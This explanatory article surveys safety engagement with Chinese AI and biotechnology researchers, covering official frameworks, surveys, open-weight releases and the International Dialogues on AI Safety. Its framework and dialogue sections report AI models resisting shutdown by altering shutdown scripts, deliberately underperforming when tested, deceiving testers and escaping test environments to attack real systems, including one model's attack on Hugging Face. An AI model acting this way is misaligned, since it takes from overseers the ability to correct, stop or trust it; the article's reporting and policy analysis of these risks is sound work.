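# Engaging Chinese researchers on AI and biotechnology safety

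## What does it mean to engage Chinese researchers on safety?

Engaging Chinese researchers on safety means working with scientists in China on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and of genetic engineering. The foreign participants are mostly scientists, non-profit groups, funders and companies, and they usually act without a government mandate. Their work ranges from giving a talk at a Shanghai conference to trying to agree on a common testing standard. In AI, much of this work is between China and the United States, two leaders in the field whose governments distrust each other.

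AI and biology have separate experts and separate histories of exchange, but the Chinese leadership groups them together. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng pointed to the official study materials for that year's Communist Party plenum, a meeting that sets the government's direction. The materials class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

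### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI or biology to do harm, for example by criminals or terrorists. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. The developer may still keep the training data private.

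Dual-use research is useful but could also be used to cause harm. For example, work on how a virus enters human cells can help a vaccine maker or a weapon maker. AI used in biology raises the same problem. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of drug-discovery models, which can find medicines but can also propose new biochemical weapons.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official and a foreign scientist can agree that AI must be *anquan* but mean different things. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports on Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Triolo writes that the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control or weapons, though this is starting to change. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still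 gave the working definition as security and information control, which includes keeping AI output within the state's content rules. Translation can hide the difference, and Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *China x AI Reference list* that official English versions of Chinese documents sometimes differ in meaning from the Chinese.

### Who is engaged, and by whom

A foreigner is unlikely to find a Chinese counterpart to the American AI safety non-profits. According to the Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode about two weeks of meetings in China, university researchers on ordinary academic careers do the equivalent work. Some are very senior. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is arguably the country's most respected computer scientist. Xue Lan, another leading academic, chairs the science ministry's AI ethics committee. In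 biotechnology, the counterparts are virologists, geneticists, biosafety specialists and the firms that make custom DNA.

State-backed laboratories fall between universities and companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models and also runs OpenCompass, a platform that tests other developers' models on hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo considers it perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator, but found little public evidence that it can require companies to show it their models before release. The nearest equivalent in Beijing is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its head, Huang Tiejun, is also a professor at Peking University, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* The US Commerce Department has put the academy on its entity list, a trade blacklist, so the choice of partner can have legal consequences.

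Companies build most of the models the public uses. Graylin left Shanghai with the impression that China's frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance requirement and seldom as a research goal of their own.

Other Chinese organisations advise officials or write technical rules. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank IAPS, sorts several of them by the functions of government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It lists TC260, a committee of the national standards body, under standards, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance under international cooperation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, evaluates companies' models. Since early 2025, a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has represented several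 such organisations abroad.

The foreign participants include scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and the organisers who arrange meetings. The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, works on biological as well as nuclear dangers. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work, and AI companies take part directly when they sign safety commitments alongside Chinese developers.

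Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance, according to Ng, who works there, and it doesn't fit neatly on either side. It explains Chinese policy to foreigners in English, and its public website, in Chinese and English, scores 47 frontier models for capability and safety. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credits it as Shanghai AI Laboratory's partner on a framework for managing frontier risks. Foreigners who don't read Chinese get much of their information about the field from Concordia.

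### The channels, from loosest to tightest

Researchers can attend a conference without committing to anything. The main one for AI is WAIC, held every July. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on an earlier year's meeting describes it as a hub for workshops, policy dialogues and side events. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the speakers at the organization's own forum at WAIC in 2026.

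One form of engagement is signing a joint paper, as Yao and Xue did with *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), alongside Bengio and other Western scientists. Another is advising on a report. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio (2026) chaired, has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Panel members gave only technical feedback and the report endorses no policy, so a Chinese name on it doesn't show what Beijing would accept.

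Training and exchange last longer and need visas, money and a host. When Tsinghua's College of AI launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, the hub's organisers said they wanted to send students abroad and bring in foreign residents. They named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models.

Private dialogues come next. Diplomats number talks by who is in the room:

- Track 1: talks between governments.
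- Track 1.5: talks that mix officials with private experts.
- Track 2: talks among private experts only.

Track 2 participants can propose ideas that no official could, because nobody has to defend them afterwards. Wagner and colleagues cite a journalist's 2024 count of at least 40 active US–China Track 2 dialogues, three or four of which dealt with AI.

Shared standards are more binding, because a laboratory that adopts one has to change how it works. For frontier AI, most are still proposals. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A more modest proposal from one conference session would have countries share a list of incident types, a reporting form and thresholds for raising the alarm, while keeping their own laws.

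Official talks are the most formal channel, and they moved quickly in 2026. President Trump's visit to China in May led to an agreement to resume government talks on AI. In September, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the dialogue is meant for sharing testing methods. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

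### How influence could work

Outsiders may change what individual scientists believe. A researcher who comes to think that a future system could escape control may choose different problems, teach different things and speak up in public. Views have certainly changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over two years in how China's AI community discusses safety. It is hard to credit foreigners with that shift, because Chinese scientists read the same papers and watch the same models improve with or without foreign visits.

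Outsiders may also supply common tools and standards. A test for whether a model deceives its users works the same in Shanghai as in London, and people can run it without sharing its inventor's fears. The slides at the Tsinghua launch showed the logos of the British government's AI Security Institute and of Western non-profits such as Apollo Research and METR, as prior work and inspiration. Most of this borrowing requires no meetings, which is a reason to lower estimates of how much meetings add.

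Lastly, outsiders may give Chinese scientists arguments to use with their own government. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* reports that in July 2024 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly urged China to found a safety institute so that it could join the network other countries were building. The foreign network was therefore part of their case. CnAISDA appeared the following year, and *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to leading domestic experts.

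The party-state narrows each of these routes. Scientists who change their minds may have little room to act. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain both scientists and companies. One professor who has published extensively on AI safety told the podcast's host that *AI 2027*, a widely read American forecast, was "too political". Work on tools and standards is difficult because both companies and officials seem to regard standard-setting as the government's job. The host's best guess is that this is why Chinese companies signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 but never published the risk frameworks they had promised. Officials also choose which arguments they will hear. Graylin judged in July 2026 that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far, and that proposals about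 criminals and terrorists using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. That may already be too pessimistic, since Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

The same system can also spread an idea widely once someone inside it is persuaded. One person may hold a professorship, run a laboratory and sit on a ministry committee, so changing that person's mind can influence several institutions. The government can also order companies to adopt safety tools. Chinese developers must register their generative AI services and submit their own safety assessments, and Ng points out that regulators who began to worry about biological weapons could simply add that subject to the assessment. Regulators have shown that they are willing to hold companies back. For roughly six months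 in 2023, they let no Chinese firm launch a ChatGPT-style service while they wrote the rules. Arguments spread most easily when the leadership has already spoken about the subject. The 2024 plenum called for oversight systems for AI safety, and Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC in 2026 asked for better safeguards against loss of control, which presumably makes the subject safer for a professor to raise. However, Wagner and colleagues caution against any sentence that begins "China does X", because the state's agencies and officials have their own aims.

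### The case for engaging

Supporters of engagement argue that the harms cross borders. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can infect people in other countries, and open-weight models spread even faster. The podcast's host found Chinese officials and researchers fairly relaxed about releasing these models, partly because they believe the state could withdraw a dangerous one at home by pressing cloud providers, delisting the model and finding unregistered operators by their electricity use. No other government has that power, so a release that China could reverse inside its own territory would be permanent everywhere else. A pathogen that someone abroad designed with the model's help could still reach China. On this view, outsiders can tell Chinese scientists something that bears directly on China's own safety.

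American AI models can be dangerous too. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Graylin and colleagues report that defenders turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after an American model refused to help.

Supporters also say none of this requires friendship. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to keep encounters between their navies from turning into battles, though they expected to remain adversaries. Guest and Williams see private dialogues as a way to pass on good safety practice and possibly as a step toward international institutions. The introduction to *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a Chinese podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk.

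### The case against

Critics worry most that engagement will pass on capabilities. Many safety techniques also make a model more useful. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, and so safer, but also more valuable to whoever owns it, including an army. Participants can also reveal something about what a company can do by mentioning which research areas it is paying for. For those who regard Chinese AI as a threat in itself, as CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) does, even a small transfer is a loss. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

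Foreign scientists who endorse a Chinese safety agenda in which *anquan* includes censorship may also help make censorship look like ordinary safety practice. Graylin sets out a similar objection, that joining the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could make Chinese standard-setting look multilateral. Twenty-nine countries founded the organization in Shanghai in July 2026, none of them a major Western democracy. Some American policymakers also complain that the United States has to make concessions just to get a dialogue.

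Engagement may also achieve nothing. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Scientists who already agree can meet for years without influencing decision-makers. Many of the Chinese people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep any agreement it made.

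## What do Chinese AI researchers think of the risks?

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have publicly warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival. It is hard to know how many of their colleagues agree, because there appears to be no representative survey of Chinese AI researchers. The evidence is indirect and comes from public statements, a survey of students, published papers and official guidance. It suggests that concern is real and has grown, and that practical work has gone further on misuse, especially hacking, than on loss of control.

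### Statements by leading scientists

In June 2025, Andrew Yao warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. The same year, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

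Xue Lan sat on the same panel, but he complained that international agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, a view someone could hold without fearing extinction. Zhang Ya-Qin's call for a national safety institute is also better evidence of what he wants the state to build than of which dangers worry him most.

Apart from Zhang's, these statements all appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI chose the quotations to show that prominent Chinese figures want to coordinate on AI, and it included no sceptics. It also writes that Yao, Zeng and Xue have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the only words of Xue's it quotes are the ones about fragmented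 agreements. The memo gives a reference for each quotation, so it is good evidence that these people hold these views, or at least are willing to voice them, but it can't show how common the views are.

A fairer method is to follow the same people over time, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* does with three scientists, including Huang Tiejun of the Beijing academy. All three responded to both immediate concerns and longer-term dangers, and their positions were broadly reasonable, though vague in some details. Their views are probably more typical of senior scientists than Zeng's speeches are.

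Chinese scientists speaking at the United Nations or beside an American senator have some reason to say what foreigners hope to hear, so their remarks to Chinese officials are more informative. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chaired the first meeting of an AI safety working group at TC260, the national standards committee. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. His vice-chairs came from bodies such as the industry ministry's think tank and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

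The scientists' warnings have also reached other fields. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited them in an essay arguing that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI systems. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned in another journal that people could strip the safeguards from a model and use it to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which summarises both essays, reports that Zhou sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

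### Surveys

The closest thing to a survey of Chinese AI researchers is Corvino and Li's (2024) poll of more than a thousand students at China's two leading universities, published in *Survey*. The best-known surveys of researchers come from AI Impacts, an American group that has polled the field several times since 2016. Its sample is international, so the results are only a rough guide to Western opinion. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, describes the 2023 survey and the objections to it.

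| | Chinese students | International researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 510 at Tsinghua University, 518 at Peking University | 2,778 respondents, from about 20,000 invited |
| Date | April 2024 | 2023 |
| Question | Whether AI will do more good than harm for society | How likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
| Result | 80% agreed or strongly agreed that it will; 7.5% leaned the other way | Half put the probability at 5% or more |

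These results don't show that the Chinese are more relaxed about AI, because someone can expect it to do far more good than harm and still see a 5% chance of disaster. When Corvino and Li asked students about particular dangers, they worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk, which ranked above wealth inequality. Surveillance is a politically sensitive subject in China, so this ranking suggests that many respondents weren't simply giving the safe answer. In the same survey, 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while about a quarter thought it would be safe either way.

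Elite students aren't AI researchers, though some will be, and the survey of them is more than two years old. Only about one in seven of those invited took part in the international survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused because he thought the questions took the existential threat for granted. Surveying researchers in both countries with the same neutral questions would settle more than collecting more quotations, and it would not cost much.

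### Research papers

Papers take months of work and computing time, so they are some evidence of what researchers consider worth doing. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the six months to May 2024. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. Topics included making a model forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for whether a model seeks power or is aware of itself.

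Chinese researchers have since also taken up subjects that would be familiar to safety researchers in London or Berkeley. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists work on safer models for designing proteins and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves. Researchers at Peking University led a paper on AI deception, to which Concordia staff contributed.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences created PACEbench because they thought existing hacking tests were too easy and artificial. They built networks of several machines, didn't tell the model which ones were vulnerable, and added real defences. The seven frontier models they tested could exploit some simple, single flaws but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The team concluded in 2025 that models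 weren't yet a significant threat in real attacks. By September 2026, TC260 was writing that advanced models had repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks on their own and broken out of test environments.

A count of papers is limited evidence of what researchers believe. The count depends on what Concordia classes as frontier safety, and without the total number of Chinese AI papers, nobody can say whether safety papers are a large share. Some authors probably choose a safety topic because it is new and easy to publish. Still, a group that spends a year measuring self-replication presumably doesn't think the idea is absurd. The 11 active groups are also enough for a foreign researcher to find colleagues.

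### The official safety framework

TC260 has published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. Each framework lists risks paired with countermeasures. The frameworks are useful evidence because many experts work on them. The acknowledgements in the second version include leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The frameworks show what Chinese specialists and their regulator can agree to publish, and individual specialists may believe more or less than that.

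TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) presented itself as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 diplomatic proposal. It divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. It already included loss of control. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) points out that the framework considered the possibility that AI would become autonomous and try to seize control from humans.

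Version 2.0, released in September 2025, covered catastrophic risks at much greater length. The drafters warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and proposed keeping sensitive material in those fields out of the training data. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) single out this treatment of weapons as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably learn dual-use knowledge in training. To address loss of control, the drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix also put human control systems first among its principles for trustworthy AI, so that people keep the final decision. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, called the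 discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete about loss of control. It says that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that ignored an order to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and that broke out of isolated test environments and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last description fits the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. The preface also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and the question of whether people will be able to foresee and control the technology's speed and direction.

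The same document lists export controls as a supply-chain risk. The drafters complain that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. They also describe promoting AI innovation as the top priority. Someone who searches the text only for passages about loss of control will find plenty, but may misjudge how important that risk is to the drafters relative to everything else.

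None of the three versions is binding. In an interview carried by 华侨网 in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework as a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after Version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and rules on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Work on frontier risks has moved more slowly, and a standards body's 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned these risks only briefly.

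### Disagreement over priorities

The clearest dissent comes from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. In a November 2025 report, it proposed ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It rated severe harms that are already likely with current systems as high priority, data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as medium, and loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as medium to low.

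CAICT rated the severity of the danger as very high and asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The danger still ranked low because of the other two factors, since CAICT saw little chance of such an event soon and thought the technology immature. A regulator with limited staff could reasonably start with harms that are already happening. However, this method puts off any danger that is remote today but would leave little time to react, and the escapes of 2026 make the estimate of low likelihood harder to defend. By spring 2026, CAICT had expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, Concordia AI reported.

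The November report left out biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed the importance of these risks. A government white paper on arms control that month flagged the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but did not mention AI in its section on biology. Concordia thinks the mention of chemicals may simply have been meant to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just co-hosted. Foreigners who want to discuss AI and biological weapons in China will find informed people, but until recently they could not point to a consistent official position.

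Experts and political leaders also differ in how much they talk about these risks. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University presented a report with contributions from around 40 experts. They described risks to "even human survival" and proposed emergency procedures that could halt experiments and withdraw models. The official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 narrowed that gap.

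Support for keeping AI under human control doesn't extend to slowing its development. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Many in China suspect that a pause would preserve the American lead. Chinese scientists who privately favour a pause therefore have good reason to keep quiet, which is another problem with counting public statements.

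### What developers do

In November 2025, CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused more sophisticated prompts less than 40% of the time. These figures are more credible than most because CAICT is state-affiliated and has little to gain from embarrassing Chinese companies.

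Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks four dangers from AI models over time: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that Concordia built the platform because developers' published assessments of their own models aren't standardised or independently checked, and one-off tests by outsiders can't show whether risks are rising.

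In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety on loss of control had stagnated. A second version of the platform followed in July, and by August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the jump may come from the change of version, and the headline results cover foreign models as well as Chinese ones, so they don't show that Chinese developers are worse. The uneven progress on misuse and loss of control still fits the rest of the Chinese evidence, in which companies are working on misuse, the problem regulators can already see.

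Developers have started to change their practices too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risk, but judged disclosure inadequate across the industry. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a safety department.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, went furthest with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). Moonshot gave up some capability for safety, but the model it released was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%.

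Filtering the training data matters more than the score because it is harder to undo than the usual safeguard. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. If the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to supply it, which takes data and skill. TC260 had recommended this filtering for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in Version 2.0. In Moonshot's case, the remaining 81% suggests that a model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming text, where useful and dangerous material are hard to separate. Biology may be easier to filter, because fewer ordinary users need the dangerous parts.

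### How Chinese experts weigh open release

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so their safeguards matter well beyond China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute that the hacking abilities of leading open models are four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. Users can often remove open models' safeguards easily. A dangerous ability that an American company keeps behind a monitored service could therefore be available without monitoring within a year.

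Chinese officials have known about the problem for some time. Version 2.0 of the framework contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models, and that a flaw in one base model would spread to everything built on it. Its only countermeasure was stronger assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. In Version 3.0, TC260 added that people may remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy.

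Version 3.0 covers the faults of closed models in the same paragraph as those of open ones. With a closed model, one company designs the safety rules, outsiders have trouble auditing them, and users can't adjust them. Many Western safety researchers treat open release as the special case that needs justifying, whereas TC260 compares open and closed release as two imperfect options.

Releasing models openly also has large benefits for China. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that DeepSeek's open release showed the world, and probably many Chinese officials, that China was not as far behind as they had thought. Alibaba's Qwen models then put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. China also earns goodwill by sharing its models, because American companies keep even their older ones closed. The article concludes that the Chinese authorities did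 not consider the risk unacceptable, since they allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 tested that judgement. Within a day, the model had displaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard. The next day, Xi urged his audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", in the same speech as his warning about control. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) takes the two remarks as a sign that limits may now be necessary. Earlier that month, policy analysts had said in Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) that regulation might soon change.

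So far Beijing has preferred conditions to a ban. Version 3.0 lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, which makes users partly responsible. Wen argues for stricter requirements where the danger is high and lighter ones elsewhere. In October, Concordia AI judged that China's new controls on AI exports did not mean the end of open weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with enough data and computing power can now try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

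## What have dialogues on AI safety achieved?

Private dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists have led to joint statements and meetings with senior officials. Participants also asked for some measures years before governments agreed to anything similar. It is much harder to show that the dialogues caused a government to act. China and the United States have agreed on only a few things about AI since 2024, and each agreement can be explained about as well without the scientists' influence.

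### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) offer the best evidence, because the participants publish a signed statement after each meeting. Bengio, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the series in 2023. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares it with the Cold War conferences where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons. Those conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

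The numbers of signatories below come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Signatories | Main requests to governments | Main requests to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19, of whom 4 were based in China | Register powerful models, track incidents, define red lines | Accept outside audits, spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
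| Beijing, March 2024 | 24, of whom 13 were based in China | Enforce five red lines, make market access depend on them | Show that models won't cross the lines, spend a third on safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31, of whom 11 were based in China | Prepare for emergencies together, pay for research on verification | Make a detailed safety case before deploying the most capable models |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32, of whom 15 were based in China | Agree on red lines that others can verify | Test and monitor models, design them to be safe from the start |
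| London, April 2026 | Included all four founders | Protect critical infrastructure, require testing before release | Restrict dangerous capabilities to verified users |

The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants wanted to inform talks between governments. The Chinese signatories were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In its Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023), the group asked for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. It also proposed requiring operators to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line, but left the red lines to be defined later.

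The Beijing participants drew them five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
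- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things.

Under the statement, developers would have to prove that their models were safe, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to the world market. The chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research signed it, but nobody from a leading American developer did. According to IDAIS, which organised the dialogue, the scientists presented the red lines the next day to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". IDAIS didn't name the officials.

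The red lines would be hard to apply as they stand. An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to the line on cyberattacks, but the statement sets no figure for "serious" losses, and no government had appointed anyone to decide whether the attack crossed the line.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice six months later, describes three institutional processes. National authorities would meet in an international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and planning for emergencies. Developers whose models passed an early-warning threshold, a level of capability close to a red line, would have to submit a safety case. A safety case is a quantitative argument that the design is safe, strong enough to convince other scientists. Governments and philanthropists would fund research on verification, so that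 one country could check another's claims without seeing its secrets.

The Venice signatories came from a wider range of institutions. They included Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, Anthropic's Sam Bowman, a senior Singaporean official and former Irish president Mary Robinson. They asked governments to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from the contest over capabilities.

In Shanghai, the scientists focused on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They wrote that some models already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, noted that earlier statements had treated such risks as largely in the future. Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, signed alongside Yao, Bengio, Xue Lan and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

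Two of the Shanghai signatories worked for CAICT, which gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority four months later. An employee's signature is therefore weak evidence of what their organisation will prioritise.

### From loss of control to criminals and terrorists

The group's London statement, published in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mostly about people who would use AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. The signatories expected non-state actors "with minimal capacity" to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They thought that some damage was already likely, but that quick action could still keep it from harming whole societies. They expected biological misuse a little later. Loss of control appears near the end, among the later risks for which they thought hacking should serve as a warning.

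The group asked for verified defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, to get a new model early so that they could repair the flaws it finds before anyone else can exploit them. It also asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a "legal compact" because voluntary commitments weren't enough. For biology, it asked for tiered oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels and for compulsory checks on orders of custom DNA.

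Some of this is awkward for Chinese companies, which release more open-weight models than anyone else. The signatories, including Yao and Zhang, called delays particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after its release. Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Xi praised open source in Shanghai. Chinese participants in these dialogues evidently don't just repeat their government's position.

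Across the five meetings, the emphasis moved from general cooperation to red lines, then to misaligned systems and then to attackers, though the statements overlap more than their titles suggest. The Oxford group had already warned about terrorists and asked for red lines, and every later group repeated requests that governments hadn't met. The request for money faded, however. The Oxford and Beijing signatories wanted a third of AI research spending to go to safety. The Venice signatories asked for international funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of that spending, and the London signatories gave no figure. No leading developer, including Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the request, appears to have reported spending a third.

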